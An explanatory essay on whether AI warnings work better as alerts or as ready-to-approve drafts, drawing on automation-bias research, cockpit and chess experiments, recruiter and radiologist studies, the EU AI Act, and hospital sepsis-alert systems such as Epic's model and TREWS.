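# Alerts and drafts: how the form of an AI system's warning changes what people do with it

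## What differs between an alert and a draft

Hospitals, airlines, banks and software companies use automated systems, many now built on AI, to watch for signs that something is going wrong. A risk signal is an output from such a system indicating that a case may need action. The same signal can reach a person as either an alert or a draft. An alert is a notification that the recipient must investigate before deciding what to do. A draft is a response the system has already prepared, such as a message, order, report or code change, and it takes effect when a person approves it. The choice of form may affect how much work people do, what they pay attention to and which mistakes they make.

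Suppose a hospital patient's breathing and heart rate have both risen over the afternoon, and software that reads the ward's monitoring data calculates a high risk that the patient is deteriorating. An alert would show the doctor one line with the patient's name and the words "high risk". The doctor would then have to open the record, look at the trend and the latest blood results, perhaps walk to the bedside, form a view of the cause, and write any orders. A draft would give the doctor an order for blood tests, fluids and an antibiotic, with the doses filled in, ready to sign. The doctor would then have to judge whether the order fits this patient. Judging that well requires knowing the same facts, but the doctor can sign without looking them up.

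An approval prompt is similar to a draft but has little to read or edit. It is a yes-or-no request to permit one action. For example, it might be a box with the words "Page the intensive care team?" and two buttons.

### What form consists of

The alert and the order on this ward differ in several ways, most obviously in how much of the decision the software has already made. Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, has a standard vocabulary for this. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

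On the ward, sensors acquire the readings and software analyses them into a risk score. An alert stops there and leaves the doctor to choose an action and carry it out. With a draft, the software also selects an action, and once the doctor signs, it may carry that action out by sending the order to the laboratory and the pharmacy. On the model's ten-level scale of automation, a draft is at the fifth level, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At the sixth, the person has only a limited time to veto before the computer acts.

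Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to guide choices about what to automate, because they held that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Experiments on the stages may not predict behaviour well in a real hospital or control room, so the stages are safer to use for describing systems than for predicting how people will respond to them. Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of the studies in a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues had people do several tasks at once in a laboratory, and that only four of the 18 included any participants who were not students.

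The default, meaning what happens if the recipient does nothing, is easy to overlook because it is often the same for alerts and drafts. An unread alert and an unsigned order both leave the patient untreated. But a hospital could set its software to pass an unanswered alert to a senior doctor after ten minutes. It could also let a prepared order go ahead unless somebody cancels it. That order would no longer be a draft in the sense used here, because it would take effect without anyone's approval.

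Alerts and drafts also differ in whether accepting or rejecting them is easier. Dismissing an alert takes a click, while acting on it takes minutes of investigation and writing. A draft order can be signed with a click, but rejecting it means working out what is wrong and perhaps writing another. A tired doctor who always took the easier option would treat too few patients when given alerts and too many when given drafts. Designers can shift this balance without changing the form by requiring a reason for dismissing an alert, or by having the doctor enter the latest blood pressure before signing a draft.

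Signals also differ in whether they interrupt the recipient or wait in a list. Alerts and drafts can each do either, although people tend to think of alerts as interruptions and drafts as items in an inbox. An alert can be a quiet entry in a list, and a draft can be an order that appears in a pop-up window for immediate signature. A list lets the recipient triage alerts, sorting them by urgency and deciding which get further work, while interruptions make the recipient deal with each signal as it comes.

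The number of signals also matters, because a doctor can properly investigate two alerts in a shift but not sixty. That number depends partly on the form, since a hospital that finds drafts quick to handle may be tempted to lower the threshold and send more of them.

A hospital that replaces alerts with drafts usually changes several of these features at once. If patients then get treatment sooner, the cause may be the prepared order or the doctors' relief at no longer being paged. Separating these explanations requires sending the same signal in both forms and keeping everything else fixed, which few studies do.

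### How many signals are right

Drafts and alerts both inherit the errors of the signal behind them, and when the condition is rare those errors are more numerous than the accuracy of the software suggests. Suppose that software screens 10,000 patients, of whom 1%, or 100, are truly deteriorating. It detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. It therefore produces 90 true signals and 495 false ones, 585 altogether. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be right, is

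90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%.

The software in this example is fairly good at its task, but more than five in six of its alerts are false. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) explain in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that the share of alerts that are correct (the positive predictive value) depends on the share of cases that are critical (the base rate) as well as on the quality of the detector. If the same software screened 10,000 patients of whom 10% were deteriorating, it would flag 900 correctly and 450 wrongly, so two-thirds of its alerts would be right.

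The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that really are safe. In the 1% example, the software leaves 9,415 patients unflagged and is wrong about ten of them, so its negative predictive value is 99.9%. Manzey and colleagues point out that people who work with such a system can learn its positive and negative predictive values from experience, but never directly see its detection rate or false alarm rate. The staff of this ward would learn that an unflagged patient is nearly always safe and that an alert is usually wrong.

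The next figures are invented. They carry the example forward to show how the form could change the work and the mistakes.

| | 585 alerts | 585 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each | 6 minutes to investigate | 2 minutes to review |
| Time for all | 58.5 hours | 19.5 hours |
| Assumed lapse | Staff ignore 30% of alerts | Reviewers catch only 80% of wrong drafts |
| Result | 27 true cases missed | 99 wrong actions go through |

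Staff who ignore 30% of the alerts still spend about 41 hours on the rest, twice as long as the drafts take. The ten patients the software never flagged get no help under either form. The table's figures are optimistic for both forms because they are calculated as if everyone who investigates an alert reaches the right conclusion and reviewers sign all 90 correct drafts.

Whether 27 missed patients are worse than 99 unnecessary orders depends on what was ordered. On these figures, drafts do less harm if missing a deteriorating patient is more than about 3.7 times as bad as carrying out an unnecessary order. That is surely true for a blood test, but it may not be for a drug with dangerous side effects.

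The comparison also depends heavily on the assumed lapse rates. If reviewers caught only half of the wrong drafts, about 248 wrong actions would go through and the factor would rise from 3.7 to about 9. If staff ignored 60% of the alerts, 54 true cases would be missed and the factor would fall below 2. So a hospital would need to know how often its own staff ignore alerts and sign wrong drafts. Both rates are likely to change as people learn about the system and adjust to it.

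### Trusting too little

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of responding to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the system warns, as when a nurse goes to the bedside because an alert has arrived. Reliance is assuming nothing is wrong when the system is silent, as when the nurse attends to other patients because no alert has arrived. Meyer argued that false alarms mainly reduce compliance and missed cases mainly reduce reliance. Later experiments only partly support this, and some of those reviewed by Manzey and colleagues found that false alarms reduced both.

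The cry-wolf effect is the loss of compliance after repeated false alarms, named after the fable and Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984). It is a concern for public warnings as well as control rooms. University College London's Warning Research Centre (2023) notes that people take less anticipatory action over time for hazards with a high share of false alarms. Alert fatigue is a broader term for responding less to alerts after receiving many that were false, repeated or unimportant. Even a correct alert can add to it if a nurse already knew about the patient's condition.

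In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, people responded to alarms quickly when at least 39% of them were right and slowly when only 25% were. The 15% in the ward example is below both figures.

Manzey and colleagues then ran their own experiments over a wider range, in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. In the first, 56 students did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product, about six a minute. They had five seconds to decide whether to send each container back for rework. In every group, the alarm system caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were faulty, so that in the five groups 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were right. Participants learned how often the alarms were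 right through practice and then saw the true figures, but they had no way to check an individual alarm.

When 10% of the alarms were right, participants acted on about 16% of them by the second half of the session. When 70% or 90% were right, they acted on nearly all of them. But individuals differed widely. Of the 35 participants in the three groups where half or fewer of the alarms were right, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 acted on some and ignored others, and three acted on every alarm.

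Ignoring the alarms was a reasonable choice here. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so a participant who could not tell true alarms from false ones did best to ignore them all whenever fewer than half were right. The general rule weighs two harms. Let L be the harm of missing a true case and C the harm of acting on a false one. Acting on an unchecked signal is then better than ignoring it when

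positive predictive value × L > (1 − positive predictive value) × C.

At the ward's 15%, L has to be more than 5.5 times C. The ratio may easily be higher than that for a deteriorating patient, so a habit that worked in the simulated plant could be deadly in a hospital. The same rule applies to a doctor who signs every draft unread. If L is more than 5.5 times C, signing all the drafts does less harm than signing none.

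In the second experiment, ignoring alarms almost disappeared once participants could check them. The 80 students could open an image that always showed the true state of the container, which took them away from the arithmetic for about eight seconds. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, most participants kept checking nearly every one, although the payment scheme penalized a missed fault no more than a needless rework. In a third experiment, the check took about 14 seconds, but only three of 60 participants ignored more than 80% of the alarms. Adding another task in the fourth experiment did affect the result.

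With all this checking, participants completed fewer supply orders. They averaged about 61 in the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were right, compared with about 75 in the experiment without checks.

These studies tested only alerts, not drafts, and the students' five-second decisions are very different from a doctor's. They suggest that an alert with a low positive predictive value can still be useful if the recipient has the means and time to investigate. Staff on a hospital ward can check the patient's record and examine the patient, but finding the time is harder.

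### Trusting too much

Oddly, participants in the second experiment made the correct decision on 98% of alarms when only a tenth were right, but on 82% when seven-tenths were right. They checked almost every alarm when few were right, but when most were right they acted on many without checking, including false ones.

Skipping an eight-second check can be a sensible way to save time. It becomes automation bias when a person gives an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants, or checks it too little. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors and omission errors. A commission error is acting wrongly because the system suggested it, as when a doctor signs the antibiotic order for a patient who is breathless only from climbing the stairs. An omission error is failing to act when action is needed, as when staff are reassured by the lack of a signal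 while a patient deteriorates. A nurse who ignores a true alert also makes an omission error, but from trusting the system too little.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that automation bias leads to errors of both omission and commission when the decision aid is imperfect. Complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system too little, arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Both experts and novices showed it, and simple practice did not remove it. A senior doctor's signature on a draft is therefore weaker protection than it looks, at least on a busy ward.

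When a draft is wrong, a user can make a commission error with a single click. A draft can also hide an omission. For example, a drafted order might treat an infection when the patient is ill from internal bleeding. The doctor agrees that the patient is ill and signs the order, and nobody considers bleeding. An alert without a diagnosis would at least have left the cause open.

Approval fatigue is the tendency to check requests for approval less carefully after many have been harmless. It resembles alert fatigue, except that people let too much through instead of doing too little. It also means that more accurate drafts may not lead to fewer errors. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 900 of 1,000 drafts are right and reviewers catch 80% of the 100 wrong ones, so 20 get through. The developer then improves the system until 950 are right. If the reviewers, who now seldom find anything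 to correct, catch only half of the 50 wrong ones, 25 get through.

Organisations often require a person's approval so that someone has the power and the responsibility to stop a wrong action. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act similarly requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively and disregard or override their output, though it does not generally require them to approve every output. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, applies the article from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by safety law. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products.

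Article 14 of the AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to enable the people who oversee those systems to remain aware of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The objection seems fair for drafts, because a provider could warn every doctor about automation bias and still supply an order form that takes one click to sign and five minutes to refuse.

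## Pilots and chess players told where to look or what to do

Aviation researchers compared the two forms long before today's AI systems. In their terms, a "status display" shows the condition of the aircraft or its surroundings, such as "ice on the tailplane", and leaves the response to the pilot. A "command display" shows the response itself, such as "retract the flaps". A status display works much like an alert, while a command display is closer to a draft, although the pilot usually still has to carry out the command by hand.

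The cockpit experiments and a later one with chess players kept the task the same and varied the form of the help, so they compare those forms directly.

### Status and command displays

In an early comparison, published in 1990, Crocoll and Coury had participants identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them in a simulated air-defence task, using a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw only status information, some saw only a recommendation and others saw both. The form made little difference when the aid was right. When it was wrong, decisions worsened least among people who saw only status information.

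Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, found something similar with 27 pilots. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Each pilot flew 20 simulated landing approaches in which the aircraft ran into icing. The aid was a "smart icing system", which combines ordinary ice sensors with estimates of how far the ice has changed the aircraft's performance and handling. The researchers varied whether the system's information was accurate, when the icing began, whether it was of a familiar kind and whether the autopilot was in use.

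Icing is a demanding test because the right response depends on where the ice is, and the wrong response can turn a recoverable problem into a crash. If ice makes the wing stall, the pilot should lower the nose and add power. If it makes the tailplane stall, the pilot should pull the nose up and retract the flaps.

Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with an aid did worse than those without one, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing. The command display was probably worse because pilots could follow a wrong command without having to choose a response themselves. Pilots who read a wrong status still had to choose, and might notice while doing so that the aircraft was not behaving as expected. With only nine pilots in each group, though, a few unusually good or poor ones could have changed the size of the differences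 between groups.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) ran a similar comparison in a simulated military command post, where 18 participants decided which units should engage which targets. One version of the aid supplied only information, and three others recommended decisions. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Participants decided faster with a reliable aid than without one. When the 80% aid was wrong, accuracy fell further if it had recommended a decision than if it had supplied only information. With the 60% aid, mistakes reduced accuracy in both forms. The added harm from recommendations appeared with the 80% aid, perhaps because people had less reason to doubt it.

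Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Whether that holds elsewhere depends on how much a command adds when it is right. Let r be the share of signals that are right, G the extra benefit of a command over a status when the aid is right, and H the extra harm when it is wrong. The command display is better when

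r × G > (1 − r) × H.

In Crocoll and Coury's experiment, G, the advantage of a correct command over a correct status, was close to zero, so even rare errors would favour the status display. When G is large, a command display can be the better choice even if the aid is sometimes wrong. For example, if H, the added harm of a wrong command over a wrong status, is four times G, the aid would have to be right more than 80% of the time for the command display to be better.

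G is probably largest when there is no time to think. Collision-avoidance systems on airliners use both forms. They first announce that another aircraft is close, then tell the pilot to climb or descend if the two keep converging.

### The same chess position, flagged or solved

In chess, r can be almost 1. Chess programs play far better than any person, so the move they recommend is nearly always as good as any on the board. Researchers can therefore use chess to test whether even a correct recommendation has drawbacks.

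Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2025) studied about 300 chess players from 55 countries for their working paper *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*. The players ranged from amateurs to elite professionals, and 36 held master titles. They played full games under three conditions. In some games, software flagged some critical positions without suggesting a move (an "attention signal"). In others, it showed the best move in such positions (an "action signal"). In the remaining games, the players had no help.

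The researchers summarise their results in *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, an article in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge. Players who received an action signal moved quickly and usually well, but on the following moves, without help, they took longer and made more mistakes. Players who received an attention signal slowed down and thought. Their next move improved less than with an action signal, but they also played better on the moves after it. Both kinds of signal gave better results than no help. The article reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so it doesn't show how much of the initial gain from an action signal players later lost.

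The researchers call the later decline the "uncharted waters" effect. They attribute it to a break in the player's train of thought and to reduced effort. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." But laziness alone would not explain why players then took longer over their next moves. Working out a move also involves working out the opponent's likely replies, so a player who is given the move has more left to work out on the next turn.

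Something similar could happen on a hospital ward. A doctor who investigates an alert and writes the order has formed a view of what is wrong with the patient, and can start from that view if the patient gets worse. A doctor who signed a prepared order may have the same treatment under way without knowing why it is failing.

Strong players made far better use of attention signals than weak players did. INSEAD Knowledge reports that attention signals gave strong players more than 70% of the benefit of action signals. As a hypothetical example, suppose a strong player finds the best move in 50% of critical positions without help, 85% with an attention signal, and 100% with an action signal. The attention signal then provides 35 of the 50 percentage points gained from an action signal, or 70%. A weaker player might improve from 20% to 36% with an attention signal, which is only 16 of 80 possible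 points, or 20%.

The two players miss moves for different reasons. The strong player could find most of them but doesn't always realise when to look, while the weak player often looks and still finds nothing. This difference may also help in choosing between an alert and a draft in other settings. A senior doctor who overlooked a patient on a crowded ward may need only an alert, but a doctor in their first week may see the danger and not know which drug to order.

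Even strong players, however, benefited more from action signals. The case for attention signals depends on what happens when the software gives no help, and therefore on how often that is. In a game with a few signals and dozens of unaided moves, players are without help most of the time.

### Whether people work less when they have the answer

If people work less because they have been given an answer, they should do so outside chess too, especially when they think the answer is good. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications for mathematical ability. The applicants' true scores came from an international test of adult skills and were not obvious from their résumés. Some recruiters had recommendations from an AI tool that was right 85% of the time, some from one that was right 75% of the time, and some had none. All the aided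 recruiters got help in the same form, so the experiment tests the effect of the advice's quality rather than comparing alerts with drafts.

Recruiters with the better tool spent less time and effort on each résumé and did not improve as they went along. Those with the worse tool stayed more alert and got better at using it. Dell'Acqua called the first group's behaviour "falling asleep at the wheel", and it is often cited as evidence that better AI can lead to worse decisions. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out the accuracy of each group from the paper's regression results:

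| Help given | Accuracy of the tool alone | Accuracy of the recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker tool | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better tool | 85% | 74.4% |

The two aided groups differed by one percentage point. The clearer difference was in a score that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence in each decision, but it only just reached statistical significance. Collins doubts that this difference would replicate, but is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. He also points out that the recruiters read different descriptions of the two tools, one of which was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other to have performed "well" and made "some". The wording may have affected the recruiters more than the ten-point difference in accuracy.

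The table is also inconsistent with recruiters accepting every recommendation, because the group with the better tool would then have scored 85%. Recruiters who rejected 15% of its recommendations at random would have scored about 74%, close to the actual result. So the actual recruiters put in less work but still overruled the tool often enough to lose most of its advantage. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

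Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found the same combination in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, which supports the explanation from chess. But they also gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the value of their own judgment. The paper is about when to let an AI system decide by itself and when to have it assist a person, and these two habits together weaken the case for assistance. A person who checks less loses the benefit of careful work, and if they then follow a hunch instead of the AI, they also lose the benefit of an accurate prediction.

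Chess players can also be stubborn. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) asked tournament players to evaluate positions from past games, then let them revise their answers after advice from a stronger or weaker player. The advice didn't narrow the gap between strong and weak players, partly because the weaker players lost more by sticking to their first evaluation. The advice came from people, who are easier to doubt than a chess program, and it was about which side stood better, not which move to play. Still, the people who most need a recommendation may not accept it.

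Effort can also fall in a way that total working time would not show. In an experiment reported in *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from INSEAD, radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without an AI prediction and with or without the patient's clinical history. Without the AI, the history brought their assessments closer to a fully informed benchmark, most of all in the cases where it was most valuable. When they saw the AI's prediction alongside the history, that pattern reversed. This matters for drafts because one reason to ask for a doctor's approval is that the doctor knows things the software does not, and a doctor who sees a prepared answer may make poorer use of that knowledge.

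### Twelve weeks of asking for the move

The uncharted waters effect appeared within a single game. A later field experiment, described on the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, followed more than 200 chess-club students for 12 weeks to test how access to answers affects learning. All the students played against a program matched to their level and received the same alerts when a position contained an important opportunity. After each of these moves, the software either confirmed that the student had found the best move or showed and explained the one they had missed. The researchers also randomly gave some students a button that revealed the best move before they played.

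Students with only the alerts improved by 64%, while those who also had the button improved by 30%. Most of this gap came from students asking for help with positions that were difficult for them but within reach. They also asked more often as the weeks went by, even though they recognised that they were relying on the button too much. Glessmer (2026), discussing the study, reports that 40% of these students, the largest group, said they would prefer future training with no tips at all.

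Part of the difference could be due to practice, because students with the button played 24% fewer training games. If learning were proportional to the number of games, that would have reduced the 64% gain to about 49%. The further drop to 30% suggests that they also learned less from each game. Glessmer notes that more motivated students lost much less, while skill made no such difference. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, how much players benefited from an attention signal depended on their skill. People may need skill to use an alert, but also motivation to do so when the answer is one click away.

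The group that learned more saw answers only after making their own move. Hospital software could similarly send an alert, then show its proposed treatment once the doctor had entered one. The doctor would have to think first and could still catch a mistake by comparing the two. This would take longer than signing a draft, and the delay might outweigh the benefit for a patient who needs an antibiotic within the hour.

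*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) partly blames what developers optimise for. It describes current AI systems as short-term collaborators that are very helpful in the moment but take no account of how that help affects a person over time. A good human teacher, by contrast, sometimes holds back the answer. The paper warns that if the losses in persistence and independent performance build up with continued use, AI systems could erode the abilities they are supposed to support. This is also a safety matter for hospitals and airlines, which rely on the people using these systems to take over when the software fails.

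### Moves a player can follow up

Another possible reason for poor play after an action signal, unrelated to effort, is that the best move for a chess program may lead to a position that a person can't handle. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, built a system to address this problem. It recommends the move that gives a player of a given strength the best expected result if they then continue without help.

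The method needs two quantities. Let V(s) be the result that the player can expect from position s, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Let Q(s, a) be the result the player can expect after making move a in that position and then carrying on as usual. The benefit of recommending move a is

Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

and if the system can step in only once, it should recommend the move with the highest Q. An ordinary chess program also looks for the move with the highest value, but it assumes perfect play from then on.

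Suppose that a novice has an even position, so V is 0.5. A chess program recommends a sacrifice that wins by force, provided that the player finds the next four moves. A novice would find them 30% of the time and lose otherwise, so Q for the sacrifice is 0.3 and Δ is −0.2. A quiet move that keeps a small advantage might have a Q of 0.6 and a Δ of +0.1. The novice should play the quiet move, although the sacrifice is objectively better. (These figures are invented.)

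To estimate the real values, Narayanan and colleagues trained a neural network on 256 million positions from online games. The network predicts a player's move and the result of the game from the position and the player's rating, a measure of playing strength. In games simulated from 500,000 positions, novices rated 800 won over two percentage points more often after the system's move than after the move preferred by Stockfish, a leading chess program that assumes perfect play. The difference was about 0.3 points for very strong players, rated 2400, because that assumption matters less for better players.

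The researchers also tested the idea on 20 people in 600 games. Each game began just after one of three moves: Stockfish's choice, the new system's choice or the move of the person who had originally faced that position. The participant then played against a program that imitated a human opponent. Participants rated below 2000 did significantly better after the new system's move than after either of the others. Among the weakest players, its lead over Stockfish's move was more than 35 percentage points. Participants rated between 2000 and 2400 did equally well after the new system's move and Stockfish's.

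Those gaps are large because the researchers chose positions in which their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points. They did this because detecting a difference of one or two points in ordinary positions could have taken tens of thousands of games. The results show that a correct recommendation can leave a weaker player worse off, but not that this happens often.

They also help in interpreting the uncharted waters effect. None of these participants had worked out any of the three opening moves for themselves, so a difference in effort on that move cannot explain the results. The positions themselves differed in difficulty. In the experiment by Poulidis and colleagues, a weaker player who blundered after an action signal may have found the position too difficult, as well as being unprepared for it. Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for strong players, which makes loss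 of effort a more convincing one.

The right recommendation also depends on whether more help will follow. In simulated games with repeated interventions, novices did better with the new system's moves than with Stockfish's when the system chose up to half of their moves. For players rated 2400, the limit was about 5%. Above those levels, Stockfish's moves were better because Stockfish intervened often enough to follow them up. A hospital might face the same choice between two treatments. The drug that works best in theory may need a blood test and a new dose every six hours. If the software will prepare each adjustment, that drug may be the right one to draft. If it prepares only the first order and leaves the rest to a short-staffed night shift, a simpler drug could serve the patient better.

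### How far a chess move resembles a draft

The chess signals were almost always right, so both forms look better than they would in a hospital. A player who receives an attention signal knows there is something to find, and will usually think it worth searching. In the earlier hospital example, only 15% of alerts were right, so a doctor would usually search and find nothing. Action signals also benefit, because a player who accepts every one without checking loses little on the signalled move. The experiments on icing and targeting better show what happens when advice is wrong, and there people did worse with commands and recommendations.

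Players also had to either play the recommended move or choose another, with no way to use part of it, which makes an action signal more like an approval prompt than a draft. A drafted order for blood tests, fluids and an antibiotic can be right about two of the three. The doctor could correct the antibiotic dose and sign the rest, which might restore some of the thinking that players skipped. But two sensible items might also make the doctor less suspicious of the third. Studies of single chess moves and commands to retract the flaps cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

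## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Most hospital warnings of sepsis are false, unlike the signals given to chess players, which were almost all reliable. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The condition accounts for a third of hospital deaths in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). Survival depends on early treatment, but the symptoms are vague and doctors still miss many cases.

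Hospitals have used software to watch for sepsis for years, and these systems are probably the best-studied example of pure alerts. None of the studies in this section compared an alert with a draft of the same warning, so they can show how alerts succeed and fail but not whether drafts would have done better.

### From a score to the bedside

The Epic Sepsis Model is part of the patient-record software sold by Epic Systems, which supplies more than half of US hospitals and health systems. The model's second and current version uses the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Every 15 minutes it combines them into a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

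Aquino, writing in the pathologists' magazine CAP Today, described how one teaching hospital set up its sepsis alerts. A score of at least 6% in the emergency department, or 8% on a ward, triggered a pop-up warning that the patient might be developing sepsis. The doctor or nurse then had to decide whether infection was a plausible cause, which could mean examining the patient, and whether to order a blood culture, fluids and antibiotics. Staff responded to about 50% to 60% of the alerts within half an hour.

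### The Epic model's first version

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. The model's score reached the alert threshold in 6,971 stays, or 18%, but only 843 of these involved sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%.

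About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have needed to evaluate eight patients to find one case. The study's senior author gives the same figure in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* puts the number at 15 for alerts sent once per patient, but the published counts fit eight. That article also reports that if staff re-evaluated patients every time their score was high, they would need to see 109 to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours.

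The researchers excluded hospital stays in which staff could have received a live alert. The study's "alerts" are therefore scores above the threshold, not messages that anyone read, so the study could not measure how staff responded.

An alert also adds little if staff are already treating the patient. Only 183 of the flagged patients, or one in 38, had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. Of the septic patients the model missed, 60% got timely antibiotics anyway. Together, these figures imply that the model was more likely to flag septic patients whom doctors treated promptly (about 39%) than those they treated late (21%).

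The way Epic trained the model probably explains this. Epic defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests, so the model learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Researchers at the University of Michigan later suspected that other data in the record also reflected doctors' belief that a patient might have sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 53% when the researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

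Epic disputed the 2021 findings. As Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that a low threshold suits a rapid response team, while a higher one suits the doctors and nurses on the ward. The distinction is reasonable, since a team whose job is to check on patients can tolerate more false alarms. But the model had already missed two-thirds of the cases, and a higher threshold for ward staff would have missed more.

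### TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, had much better results. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, report figures from two years at five hospitals. The system screened 469,419 patient encounters and produced 31,591 alerts, about seven per 100 encounters. It caught 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

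Clinicians responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts from most earlier systems. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals to find out why they used this one. Few understood how it worked, and they did not think understanding it would change their decisions. They trusted it because they had watched it work, colleagues had recommended it and they could question its developers.

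They also compared it favourably with the pop-up alert it had replaced, which followed fixed rules. One doctor complained that the old alert "kept telling you to reorder lactate every time you'd open the patient's chart", even after the doctor had ruled out sepsis. (Lactate is a blood test that helps to show how severe sepsis is.)

Another likely reason is that TREWS waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending an alert. The developers added this delay after clinicians said they wanted to be able to confirm a warning at the bedside. An earlier alert would leave more time for treatment, but a doctor who examines the patient and finds nothing may dismiss it and trust the next one less. Similarly, people in Manzey's simulated chemical plant stopped ignoring unreliable alarms once they could check them.

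Adams and colleagues (2022) studied deaths among 6,877 septic patients whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients were less likely to die in hospital if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* classes the study as non-randomised. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, and clinicians' responses determined each patient's group.

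Suppose, to take an invented example, that confirming an alert within three hours has no effect on survival. Of 1,000 flagged patients, 500 have obvious sepsis, and 10% of them die. The other 500 also have another serious illness that hides the sepsis, and 20% of them die. Doctors confirm 80% of the obvious cases within three hours but only 40% of the hidden ones. Deaths are then 80 out of 600 (13%) among patients with quick confirmation and 70 out of 400 (17.5%) among the rest, so the alert seems to save lives even though it has no effect.

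Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the record, such as age and other diagnoses, but not for how ill a patient looked or how busy the ward was. The comparison could also understate the benefit if doctors responded fastest to the sickest patients. To measure the effect of the alert itself, researchers need to randomly choose which patients or wards have it.

### Sepsis alerts in 2025 and 2026

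Epic released the second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version. The researchers tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had adjusted the new model to its own past patients. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases.

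| | Epic, first version | TREWS | Epic, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 38,455 | 469,419 | 227,091 |
| Septic patients flagged | 33% | 82% | 60%, set by the researchers |
| Share of flags that were right | 12% | 38% of those evaluated | 13% to 26% |
| Alerts that staff evaluated | Not measured | 89% | Not measured |

The columns are not strictly comparable because the studies defined sepsis differently. The 38% for TREWS is also based on judgments clinicians made after seeing the alert, which may have swayed some of them.

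The second version was better than the first at every site. It usually warned one to seven hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so it seems to depend less on their suspicions than the first version did. But it can't make accurate predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At the University of Michigan, 30% of septic patients met the criteria for sepsis before the model could produce a usable score.

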